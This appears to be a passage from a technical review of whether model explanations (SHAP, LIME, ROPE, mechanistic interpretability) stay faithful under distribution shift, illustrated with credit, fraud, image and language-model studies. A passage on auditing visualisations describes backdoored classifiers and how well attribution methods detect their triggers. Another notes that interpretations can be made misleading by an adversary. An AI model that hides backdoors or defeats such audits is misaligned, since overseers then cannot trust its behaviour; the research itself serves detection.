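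The credit-score example showed that Shapley values depend on the reference data, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that a new sample changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. The change can even reverse the sign of a contribution. For a linear model, Chen and colleagues give the marginal value of feature i as

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ is its average in the reference data. With f = x1 and an input of (1, 1), the contribution of x1 is +1 when the reference average is 0. If later customers have an average of 2 and the analyst updates the reference data, the contribution becomes −1. Both numbers are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups of people.

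In a nonlinear model, even distant cases can affect the explanation of an input. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares two datasets that differ only in how the outcome depends on the features within one group of cases. SHAP's attributions for a point far from that group differed considerably between the two datasets, although the relationship near the point was the same. LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around one input, gave stable attributions.

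A bank that compares its spring and autumn explanations should therefore use the same reference data for both. Otherwise it can't tell whether the numbers changed because of the customers' circumstances or because of the reference data. But if it keeps the spring reference data, SHAP will combine an autumn household's instalment with spring incomes, and some of those combinations may not occur in either period.

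### Surrogates that fit the past equally well

Even without artificial inputs, past data may not be enough to identify the right explanation. Suppose x1 and x2 are now yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0, the model again returns x1, and x2 equaled x1 in every past case. A surrogate that returns x2 agrees with the model on all of those cases, so its measured fidelity is 100%. If x2 then becomes an independent fair coin flip, the surrogate agrees with the model on only half of the new cases. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) uses a similar example.

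More past data, including a held-out test set from the same period, would not help distinguish the right surrogate from the wrong one, because the two agree on all of those cases. A single query with the input (1, 0) would distinguish them, since the model returns 1 and the wrong surrogate returns 0. Hooker and Mentch warn against artificial inputs of this kind. Such inputs are a poor guide to how a model treats ordinary cases, but they are the only way to tell these two surrogates apart before the correlation ends.

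### How far the data must move

Li's theorem, described earlier, shows how much the data must change to expose an explanation's errors. It applies when the explanation's average loss is within ε₀ of the true relation's on the old data, but exceeds it by an average of at least δ in some region A. If a share λ of the cases is then drawn from A, the overall excess loss is at least λδ − ε₀, because the cases from A contribute at least λδ and the others can offset this by at most ε₀. A share of λ = (Δ + ε₀)/δ is therefore enough to make the excess loss at least Δ, as long as Δ is no larger than δ − ε₀. For example, if ε₀ = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.09, a share of (0.09 + 0.01)/0.5 = 0.2 is enough.

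Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the fitted model on 1% of past cases, and each disagreement counts as a loss of 1. If all the disagreements fall in a region where the two disagree half the time, that region holds 2% of the past data. If 20% of new cases are then drawn from that region and the rest follow the past distribution (λ = 0.2), the region's share rises to 21.6% and agreement falls from 99% to 89.2%. Cases from the region become more than ten times as common, although Li describes the necessary shift as small.

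The theorem requires losses to have an upper limit, which is true of disagreements between classifiers but not of squared errors in general. It also assumes that a region with a large excess loss exists, so an analyst has to establish this separately for any particular explanation. The region must have had some probability in the training distribution, because the new cases in it come from that distribution. The theorem therefore covers changes in the mix of familiar cases but not extrapolation. It does not apply to the surrogate that uses x2, which made no errors on the old data and failed only on combinations that had zero probability in the past.

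Li's summary also overstates the theorem by describing the true relation's performance as unchanged by the shift. The theorem only limits the change in the relation's average loss to λB, where B is the largest possible loss on a single case. With λ = 0.2 and B = 1, the average loss could rise by as much as 0.2, more than twice the guaranteed gap of 0.09.

Li's remedy is to combine a set of explanations that all support accurate predictions. The proof that a good set exists assumes that a badly unfaithful explanation cannot lead to near-perfect predictions by accident. This assumption is false when x1 and x2 are perfectly correlated in past data. If the true outcome is x1, an explanation based on x2 still predicts every past case correctly. Combining explanations could help if some of them are based on x1, but past accuracy gives no reason to prefer those.

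### Fitting a surrogate to possible shifts

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the ability to query the model more systematically. An ordinary surrogate E minimises its average disagreement with the model B* on the old data. Their method, ROPE, minimises the worst average disagreement over a set of shifts Δ that the analyst chooses in advance:

Ê = argmin_E max_{δ∈Δ} E_{p_δ}[ℓ(E(x), B*(x))].

Here ℓ measures disagreement, and p_δ is the old distribution with every input moved by δ. This objective is hard to compute, so ROPE finds the worst change for each past input separately and minimises the average of those worst disagreements, which is at least as large as the original objective. ROPE needs only the old inputs and query access to the model, not future data.

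In the yes-or-no example, Δ could allow a change to one feature at a time. Changing (1, 1) to (1, 0) makes the surrogate that uses x2 disagree with the model, while the surrogate that uses x1 matches the model after every allowed change. For models with numerical outputs, Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that if the average worst disagreement is at most ε, then changing one feature by an allowed amount changes the surrogate's output and the model's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average.

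The tests of ROPE used records of bail decisions, school students and hospital patients. The explanations were fitted on one state, school district or county and tested on another. The table shows their fidelity, which is the share of cases in which an explanation agreed with a five-layer neural network, first on the original group and then on the new one. The MUSE method summarises a whole model as a set of if-then rules.

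| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The version with several rule sets had the highest fidelity before and after the shift. The single logistic regression lost very little fidelity, but its fidelity was so low to begin with that it never exceeded SHAP's after the shift. A small drop in fidelity is therefore a poor measure of quality on its own. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that MUSE lost the most fidelity because it relies entirely on the training data, whereas LIME and SHAP also query the model on altered inputs.

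The comparison is slightly unfair to LIME and SHAP. Both explain one prediction at a time, so the researchers picked representative past cases and applied the explanation of the nearest one to each new case. The results show how well old explanations transferred to a new group. A bank with query access to the model could instead compute a fresh explanation for each new customer, but the experiment did not test how accurate those explanations would be.

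ROPE protects only against the shifts in Δ. In practice, Lakkaraju and colleagues limit both the size of each change and the total change across all features. A larger Δ covers more possible shifts, but a simple surrogate then has to match the model over a wider range of inputs and may match it less closely on ordinary cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant shifts are often unknown in advance. If the bank had allowed instalments to change by up to €30, the guarantee would not cover the €45 increase, from €780 to €825, that the rate rise caused.

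## How well have explanations held up on shifted data in experiments?

Few experiments track a model's explanations on real data in time order. Ozechi's fraud study does, and reports that explanations lost about 9% of their fidelity over four later periods. Part or all of that loss may come from the test itself, because changes in the inputs also affect its results.

### A fraud detector over four later periods

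Ozechi sorted about 590,000 transactions by date, trained an isolation forest on the first 60% and divided the rest into four equal windows. An isolation forest splits the data at random thresholds until it isolates each transaction. Unusual transactions take fewer splits to isolate, so they get higher anomaly scores. The method does not use fraud labels.

ExIFFI generated the explanations. It traces a transaction through every tree and scores the feature at each split. The score is the number of training cases before the split divided by the number left on the transaction's side, so it is higher when the split separates the transaction from most others.

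To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced a transaction's five highest-ranked features with their medians from the training period and recorded the relative change in its score:

|score(x′) − score(x)| / score(x).

A large change suggests that the forest relies on those features. Replacing only the top feature changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, so ExIFFI found features that mattered. Ozechi then repeated the five-feature test with four more forests, each trained on one of the later windows. The table shows the average change in score.

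| Forest trained on | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original period | 3.49% | 3.37% | 3.27% | 3.17% |
| Window 1 | 3.28% | 3.08% | 3.06% | 2.93% |
| Window 2 | 3.35% | 2.90% | 3.08% | 3.04% |
| Window 3 | 3.14% | 2.86% | 2.95% | 3.03% |
| Window 4 | 3.06% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.89% |

The original forest's figure fell by 9.1%, from 3.49% to 3.17%. Ozechi concludes that fidelity degrades as the data drift, but the fall seems to have more to do with the transactions in each window than with how unfamiliar they were to the forest. If unfamiliarity were the cause, each of the other forests should do best on its own window. Instead, all five forests had their highest figure on window 1, and the forests trained on windows 2 and 4 had their lowest figures on those windows.

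One possibility is that later transactions were less extreme. Suppose a score is 100 + 3x1 + x2, both medians are 0, and an explanation correctly names x1 as the more important feature. For the input (4, 2), replacing x1 with its median lowers the score from 114 to 102, a change of 10.5%. For (3, 2), the score falls from 111 to 102, a change of 8.1%. The measure is 23% lower for the second input, although the explanation is equally accurate for both.

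Alternatively, the scores may have come to depend on more features. The top five features' share of total importance fell from 18% to 17%, and the effective number of features rose from 206 to 222. If that spread is real, replacing five features should have less effect, and an explanation that shows the spread would be accurate. A better test would compare ExIFFI's five features with the five most influential features a search could find in the same window.

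Ozechi also describes the data as having covariate shift but no concept drift. The covariate shift is clear, since 54% to 70% of the 376 features changed detectably in each window. The evidence against concept drift is weaker, because the tests failed to detect it but did not show that there was none. A separate fraud classifier, trained on the original period, did not get significantly worse. Another classifier, trained to distinguish old transactions from new ones, was right 68% to 70% of the time, and adding fraud labels did not significantly improve its accuracy. However, only 3% to 4% of transactions were fraudulent, so even a large change in fraud patterns might barely affect that classifier's accuracy.

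Concept drift could not have caused the 9.1% fall in fidelity. Neither the isolation forest nor ExIFFI uses the labels, so changing them would not change the fidelity figures. The labels affect only the detector's measured accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct, also fell, from 0.27 to 0.20.

### Old explanations of an updated model

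Ozechi's second test is closer to what a bank faces after it retrains a model. Ozechi replaced the features that the original forest's explanations ranked highest and measured the effect on an updated forest's score. The effect was 72% to 77% as large as that of replacing the features ranked highest by the updated forest's own explanations, and about 14 to 16 times as large as that of replacing random features. The gap between the original and updated explanations did not widen over the four windows.

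According to Ozechi's results section, the updated forests in this test learned from all the data up to each window, but the methods section describes only forests trained on a single window. If the results section is right, 86% of the first updated forest's training data and 60% of the last one's were transactions that the original forest had also learned from. Old explanations might transfer less well to a model trained only on recent data.

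Isolation forests are also trained with some randomness, so two forests trained on the same data can differ. A gap that appears in the first window and never grows could come partly from this randomness rather than from drift. Testing the old explanations on a second forest, trained on the original data with a new random seed, would show how much of the gap is due to drift.

Ozechi acknowledges that the study covers one dataset, one kind of detector and one explanation method. Its four windows are also consecutive periods in a single history. A lending model with 20 features, a few of which dominate, could behave quite differently from a forest that spreads importance over more than 200 features.

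### Reviews, photographs and unusual cases

A similar measure moved in the opposite direction in an earlier study of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained classifiers on one kind of review and explained their predictions on others. They masked the words that an explanation ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, this score for the attribution method DeepLift rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 and 0.23 on two unfamiliar datasets.

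Random explanations improved by the same amount, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's advantage over chance was 0.04 on all three datasets. The scores rose because the classifier's confidence was easier to disturb on unfamiliar text. In another test, masking random words had more effect (0.27) than masking the words chosen by DeepLift (0.25) or by the model's attention weights (0.22). Of the five methods, only the one that multiplies attention weights by their gradients beat the random baseline in every test. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend reporting that baseline whenever the data shift, and their results are a good reason not to accept Ozechi's 9.1% without further checking.

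In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found a clearer decline in explanation fidelity for photographs of wild animals. They trained classifiers on pictures from some camera locations and tested them on pictures from another. The explanations came from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that contribute most to a prediction. With standard training, their fidelity score averaged 0.778 at familiar locations and 0.584 at new ones. Two training methods designed for shifted data had smaller drops, from 0.742 to 0.597 and from 0.612 to 0.520. The method with the smallest drop had the lowest fidelity at both familiar and new locations, as the single logistic regression did at first in the ROPE experiments.

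Some of Li and colleagues' other evidence concerns the model more than the explanation. At new locations, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted tree branches even though the classifier had named the animal correctly, and they call such explanations unreliable. But if the classifier was using the branches, the explanation was accurate and the fault was in the classifier. The same ambiguity affects their test on urban land data, where the explanations' "scientific consistency" fell from 0.535 to −0.113 in unfamiliar regions.

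Their remedy is to blend two images with the same label from different locations during training, and penalise the model if the explanation of the blend differs from the blend of the two explanations. Accuracy at new locations rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. But like Hase and colleagues' retraining, this produces a different model.

In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues studied unusual cases within a single dataset. They trained many models on random subsets of the data and called a case out-of-distribution if the models' predictions for it disagreed unusually strongly. On census data, exact Shapley values varied more between models for these cases than for other cases, with a variance of 0.39 against 0.07.

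Most of that increase follows from how the cases were chosen. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so when models give different predictions, at least some of their Shapley values must differ too, even if each model's values describe that model correctly. The study's direct measure of faithfulness, the correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of hiding it, averaged 0.00 for ordinary cases and −0.01 for unusual ones. Because the average was already zero for ordinary cases, this measure can't show much about whether explanations get worse on unusual ones.

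Recent work on credit has mostly measured whether explanations stay stable over time. *CredWise* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.9959 between SHAP's feature rankings for 2017 and 2018, although borrowers' use of revolving credit had changed considerably. It warns that this does not establish stability in future conditions. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the similarity between different years' explanations was 0.991 to 0.998 when comparing the sizes of the importance scores, but 0.758 to 0.912 when comparing their order. Whether explanations look stable therefore depends partly on the measure, and neither measure tests them against the model.

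### Foreseeing failures

Shaikhina and colleagues describe a case, based on a real one, in which an insurer used explanations to choose between equally accurate models. In some of the models, past accidents appeared to lower certain drivers' risk. The data scientist and a domain expert found this implausible and chose a model that ignored driving history. Once in use, the new model rated more new customers as low risk. The team suspected the model was missing dangerous drivers but could not check, because the outcomes would take months to arrive. They withdrew the model.

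Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this kind of judgement on models with a known defect. For example, they added a hospital's tag to young children's X-rays, so that a model learned to estimate age from the tag. Attributions highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but also tended to highlight it for models that ignored it. They were much less useful for a blurred background, a less visible defect.

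In a separate experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When participants had no warning about possible defects, the median rating of a defective classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only for people who had been warned and who used TCAV, a method that tests a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal defects nobody has thought of.

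Visualisations can miss a model's faults even when a computer judges them instead of a person. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared 24 deliberately abnormal image classifiers with 12 normal ones. For each of five visualisation methods, they used a computer measure of visual similarity to check whether an abnormal model's pictures stood out from those of the normal models. The methods nearly always detected models with obviously low accuracy, but an ordinary test would also have revealed these. None of the methods detected the three models trained without images of a particular class, such as backpacks. Those models had almost normal overall accuracy but got every image of the missing class wrong.

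Whether explanations reveal a hidden trigger depends heavily on the inputs. Six of the models had a backdoor, so a small change to an image's pixels made them misclassify it. On 50 ordinary images, Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method, detected only one of the six. But when Denain and Steinhardt included images with the trigger, all four attribution methods picked those images out almost perfectly. An explanation can therefore reveal a failure if someone already has an input that causes it. Before a shift, a bank usually doesn't have such inputs, and it may not have a set of normal models for comparison either.

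Once a few new cases arrive, labelling them may be as informative as using explanations. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which of two language models would do better on an unfamiliar dataset, using only ten examples from it. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. Some models assume that a sentence implies any sequence of words inside it, so they wrongly infer "The manager knew the athlete" from "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor". The researchers designed attribution scores to detect such shortcuts.

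The table shows how often each approach ranked a pair of models correctly. The models in these tests had the same architecture but different training.

| Test | Accuracy on ten labelled examples | Best attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with swapped words | 88.7% | 91.4% |
| Sequences of words | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Clauses within a sentence | 81.6% | 87.1% |

The attribution scores in the last column had an advantage because the researchers knew the shortcut in each dataset and chose scores to match it. The general-purpose scores did worse, ranging from 57% to 74% on the paraphrase test. With models of different architectures, accuracy on ten examples was less reliable (61.0% on average), but some attribution scores favoured the same model almost every time, regardless of which was better. A user who doesn't know what kind of shortcut to expect would do better to label the ten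 examples, although in lending those labels are slow to arrive.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, reports a more promising warning sign, a single feature with a large share of the total SHAP importance, which can be checked without labels from the later period. Lee trained gradient-boosted trees for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020. The study used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers designed to contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases if new data resemble the old. Coverage, the share of sets that contained the true answer, fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and 77.1 on another. It tended to fall more when the top feature's share of SHAP importance was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.833, or 0.853 when Lee included eight tasks from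 other fields.

Standard tests for a change in the inputs detected a shift in all eight supply-chain tasks but did not distinguish the models that would fail. SHAP concentration did better, but it gave a false alarm for the task with the smallest drop, where the concentration was 42.6%, above Lee's warning threshold of 40%. The correlation was only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks. Lee calculated the concentration from data collected between February and July 2020, when the pandemic had already begun. The result is therefore evidence of an early warning during a shift, but it doesn't show that SHAP values from older data would have given the same warning.

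### Advice after a model changes

*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) measures how often retraining changes the main reasons for a model's predictions. The researchers trained small neural networks, changed the data slightly, retrained from the same random starting weights and compared the explanations. The table shows how often the top three features and their signs stayed the same on two of the datasets. The researchers added small random noise to the loan data and later years to the life-expectancy data.

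| Explanation method | Loan applications | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 7% | 18% |
| LIME | 18% | 27% |
| SHAP | 19% | 13% |
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 91% |

The requirement is strict because a single different feature counts as a failure. On average, 64% of SHAP's top three features on the loan data stayed in the top three with the same sign. SmoothGrad was far more stable because it averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of an input. That averaging could also hide real changes in the model. Meyer and colleagues measured only stability, so their results don't show whether this happened.

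They also derived a limit on how far a network's weights θ can move when training resumes on changed data:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C.

Here L is the original model's sensitivity to its inputs, d is the distance between the old and new datasets, γ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and C is a small constant. The result assumes that the training loss is locally quadratic and has a unique minimum. It suggests that stronger weight decay should keep explanations more stable, as it did in the experiments. On the life-expectancy data, the average change in the gradients after full retraining fell from 0.295 with no weight decay to 0.003 with the strongest setting. Some of that drop may have occurred because the gradients themselves were smaller.

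Retraining can also invalidate advice, as it did for the borrower in Ferrario and Loi's example. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested advice from eight methods against eight kinds of model change. One method was designed to withstand small changes to a model's weights, and its advice on a breast-cancer dataset still worked 94% of the time after such changes. When the model was retrained on the same data from new random weights, the advice worked only 11% of the time.

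The retrained models were similar overall, and new starting weights changed fewer than 5% of their ordinary predictions across the four datasets. Advice is more fragile than predictions because it usually describes the smallest change that would reverse a decision. An applicant who follows it ends up just over the boundary between refusal and approval, so a small shift in the boundary can turn the approval back into a refusal. RobX, the most robust method, produced advice that worked at least 99.4% of the time under every kind of update tested, but following it generally required larger changes. A guarantee that advice will survive one kind of update is little evidence that it will survive another, so a bank would need to know how it will retrain its model before relying on such a guarantee.

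Advice can fail even if the bank keeps the same model. Suppose the model refuses households whose loan instalment exceeds 40% of their income, and it refuses a household with an income of €2,000 and an instalment of €825. The bank correctly explains that an income of €2,100 would have been enough. A year later the household earns €2,100, but its instalment has risen to €860, which is 41% of its income, and the model refuses it again. The explanation was true of the model, but it described an input with the old instalment.

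In simulations with a fixed classifier, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, 2024) found that advice failed more often as the trends in applicants' circumstances became stronger. Methods designed to tolerate uncertainty about the applicant's current details also failed. De Toni and colleagues propose searching for advice that should still work at a chosen future date, which requires a good forecast of how the applicant's circumstances will change.

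## Can a network's internal mechanisms predict what it does on unseen inputs?

Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks hope to use a network's internal mechanisms to predict what it will do on inputs it has never seen. For example, if they find that a credit model divides the instalment by income and compares the result with 40%, they can predict how it will treat a household whose instalment is 60% of its income, even if the training data contain no such household. The prediction will be wrong if the network does something different on unfamiliar inputs, or if their explanation omits a detail that matters only for those inputs.

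Three studies have tested this on transformers, the kind of network used in language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or symbols, and processes them in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which pass information between tokens. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much information it takes from each token.

### Simplified copies of a network

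In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their opening brackets. They seemed to learn a two-step method in which the first layer computed the current depth (the number of brackets still open) and the second searched for the most recent opening bracket at that depth.

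Researchers often study a layer like the second one by compressing the vectors that determine its attention into a few dimensions, which they can plot and interpret. Friedman and colleagues put the compressed vectors back into the network and compared this simplified copy with the original. A copy with only four dimensions made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect but the copy's predictions often differed, so an analyst who relied on the copy would have predicted failures that did not happen.

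The compressed vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even (its parity), and lose finer distinctions. A simpler case shows why this loss can go unnoticed. Suppose a copy predicts the next closing bracket by finding the most recent opening bracket whose depth has the same parity as the current depth. It is always right if brackets nest at most two deep, because depths 1 and 2 differ in parity. But after the string `([{}]`, the current depth is 1 and the next closing bracket should be `)`. The copy predicts `}` instead, because the brace opened at depth 3, which is also odd, and is more recent than the parenthesis.

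Another simplified copy, which gave all of the second layer's attention to the token with the highest weight, made the opposite error. It matched the original on familiar and new structures, but on strings nested more deeply than the training data it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% of the brackets right. Friedman and colleagues found that the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest weight but also gave too much to others. For example, if the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and two brackets of a different type get 30% each, the wrong type has the larger total, but a copy that uses only the highest weight gets the answer right.

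A simplified copy can therefore do worse than the original on new inputs if the part it leaves out was helping, or better if that part was causing errors. The second case is more dangerous for someone deciding whether to use a model, because the copy makes the model look more reliable than it is. Fitting the compression to more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that it would always be enough. Compression keeps the features that vary most, and a feature that matters on new inputs may be weak or rare in the data.

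The same problem appeared in larger networks trained to predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on languages they had not seen, such as JavaScript and Go, but not on Java code with deeper nesting. The effect was largest for a head that seemed to help copy names from earlier in the code. When the network had to repeat a name, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also describes interpretable replacements for networks as fragile, and warns that an adversary could exploit this to make an interpretation misleading.

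### Predicting which rule a network has learned

An analyst may not need a full copy of a network to predict its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked inside networks for clues to which of two rules each had learned. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the first j symbols of a string of length n. The two rules are

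counting: accept if o(n) = c(n)

nesting: accept if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The string `(())` satisfies both rules and `((()` satisfies neither. Every training string likewise satisfied both or neither, so a network could classify them all correctly with either rule. The test strings were like `())(`, which the counting rule accepts because it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, but the nesting rule rejects because the second `)` has no earlier `(` left to match.

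The networks differed in number of layers and heads, weight decay, starting weights and the order of their training data. All scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On the test strings, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and only three rejected every string. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it accepts half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks suppressed it only on familiar inputs. If so, even an accurate account of how these networks handled familiar strings could have missed the rule they used on new ones.

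Li and colleagues used a network's attention patterns on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow on new ones. In some heads, the attention weights at the end of a string separated the positions where c(j) exceeded o(j) from the rest. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings containing both kinds of position, and they expected a network with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings. Of all the networks that rejected more than half, 68% had a hierarchical head.

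The table compares this clue with two other predictors on networks the researchers had set aside. Each figure is the chance that the predictor ranks a network that follows the nesting rule higher than one that does not, so guessing would give 0.5. "New settings" means a combination of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen.

| Predictor | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
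| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing how a network was trained predicted its behavior better than its internal mechanisms did in familiar settings. The internal mechanisms were the better predictor in new settings, although their predictions were less accurate there than in familiar ones. A bank that trains one credit model has no population of networks to learn from and no short list of rules that the model might be following.

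### Removing the clue

A pattern that predicts a rule may not help the network follow it. Li and colleagues tested this using ablation, disabling part of a network and measuring the effect. They replaced the attention weights in every head with equal weights, which removed the patterns but left the rest of the network unchanged.

Most hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to positions with too many closing parentheses. Sign-matching heads did so only if the string also ended with too many, and otherwise gave more weight to the other positions. Both types were associated with the nesting rule, but removing the patterns made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less often and those with sign-matching heads follow it more often. Averaging attention patterns and ablating single heads gave similar results.

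Li and colleagues sorted the heads in these results by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A head's type could also change between familiar and new strings. Every test string contained equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a sign-matching head should have given less weight to positions with too many closing ones. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently gave those positions more weight. None of the violation-detecting heads made the opposite switch.

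The effect of ablation on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated (0.24) with its effect on new ones. Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. A part that seems unnecessary in an ordinary test may therefore be essential after the data change.

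*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives another example, from a tiny model with two attention heads. The model was equally accurate on ordinary inputs with either head alone. But under small changes designed to disrupt attention, one head's pattern changed at 18.3% of positions and the other's at 5.0%.

Li and colleagues repeated their study with 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb, which turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules fit the training sentences. Of the networks with a head that focused on the main auxiliary verb, 76% mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences, and 85% of the networks that followed it had such a head. These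 figures imply that about 67% of all the networks followed the correct rule, so checking for the head was only modestly better than assuming that every network did. Removing the heads had almost no effect on how the networks handled familiar or new sentences.

### Following a price through a language model

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger network, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to predict whether its answer to a particular question was right, using mechanisms that earlier researchers had identified. In one task, the model had to decide whether a price falls within a range.

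A simple algorithm for this task checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers yes if both are true. The result of each check is a causal variable, an intermediate quantity that affects the answer. The researchers need to find the part of the network's activations that represents each variable.

They do this with interchange interventions, which copy part of the network's activity from one question into another. Suppose question A asks whether $7.50 is between $5 and $10, and question B asks the same about $3. The network answers yes to A and no to B. The researchers run the network on B, record the part of its activity that they think carries the lower-limit check, and insert it while the network processes A. The algorithm would answer no if its lower-limit check failed, so the network's answer to A should change to no. If the network's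 answers after such swaps usually match the algorithm's, the researchers have good evidence that they found the right part.

A variable is often spread across many units, so the method searches for directions in the activations instead of individual units. If the rows of a matrix Q are the directions that carry the variable, the swap is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_A + QᵀQ r_B,

where r_A and r_B are the network's activations on the two questions. The first term keeps everything in A except the chosen directions, and the second fills them in from B.

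Counterfactual simulation uses the same swap to assess an answer to an unfamiliar question. Suppose a new question, with prices in pounds, asks whether £9 is between £5 and £10, and the network answers yes. If the network used the algorithm, both checks must have passed. The researchers copy the lower-limit check from the new question into familiar questions that the network correctly answered with yes, and see whether those answers change. If three of ten change to no, the check agrees with the new answer in only 70% of trials, which suggests that the network did not compute the check properly. They then repeat this for the upper limit.

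This procedure needs neither the right answer to the new question nor examples of the network's past mistakes. It can also reveal where the proposed algorithm is incomplete. Huang and colleagues noticed that the network may skip the upper-limit check and answer "no" as soon as the lower-limit check fails.

The other tasks were to find the name that appears only once in a sentence, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice questions, and follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The researchers changed each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer, and the table gives one of these changes per task. The figures show how often a method scores a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would again get 0.5. The confidence scores come from the network's output probabilities, and the probe predicts correctness from the activations at the last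 token of the prompt.

| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City's country, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

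Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests and improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. On familiar price questions, however, the probe scored higher, with 0.955 against 0.907. Someone choosing by those results would have picked the probe, which did much worse after the currency symbol changed.

The improvement was small where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. The multiple-choice questions cover subjects as different as law and algebra, and the only algorithm they share is selecting one option from a list. On the ordinary version of this task, confidence scores did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 versus 0.785).

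All the test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. If a warning system flagged 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, 80% of its warnings would be correct on a balanced test set. But the network answered 91% of the price questions correctly after the currency symbol changed, and at that accuracy only about 28% of the warnings would be correct.

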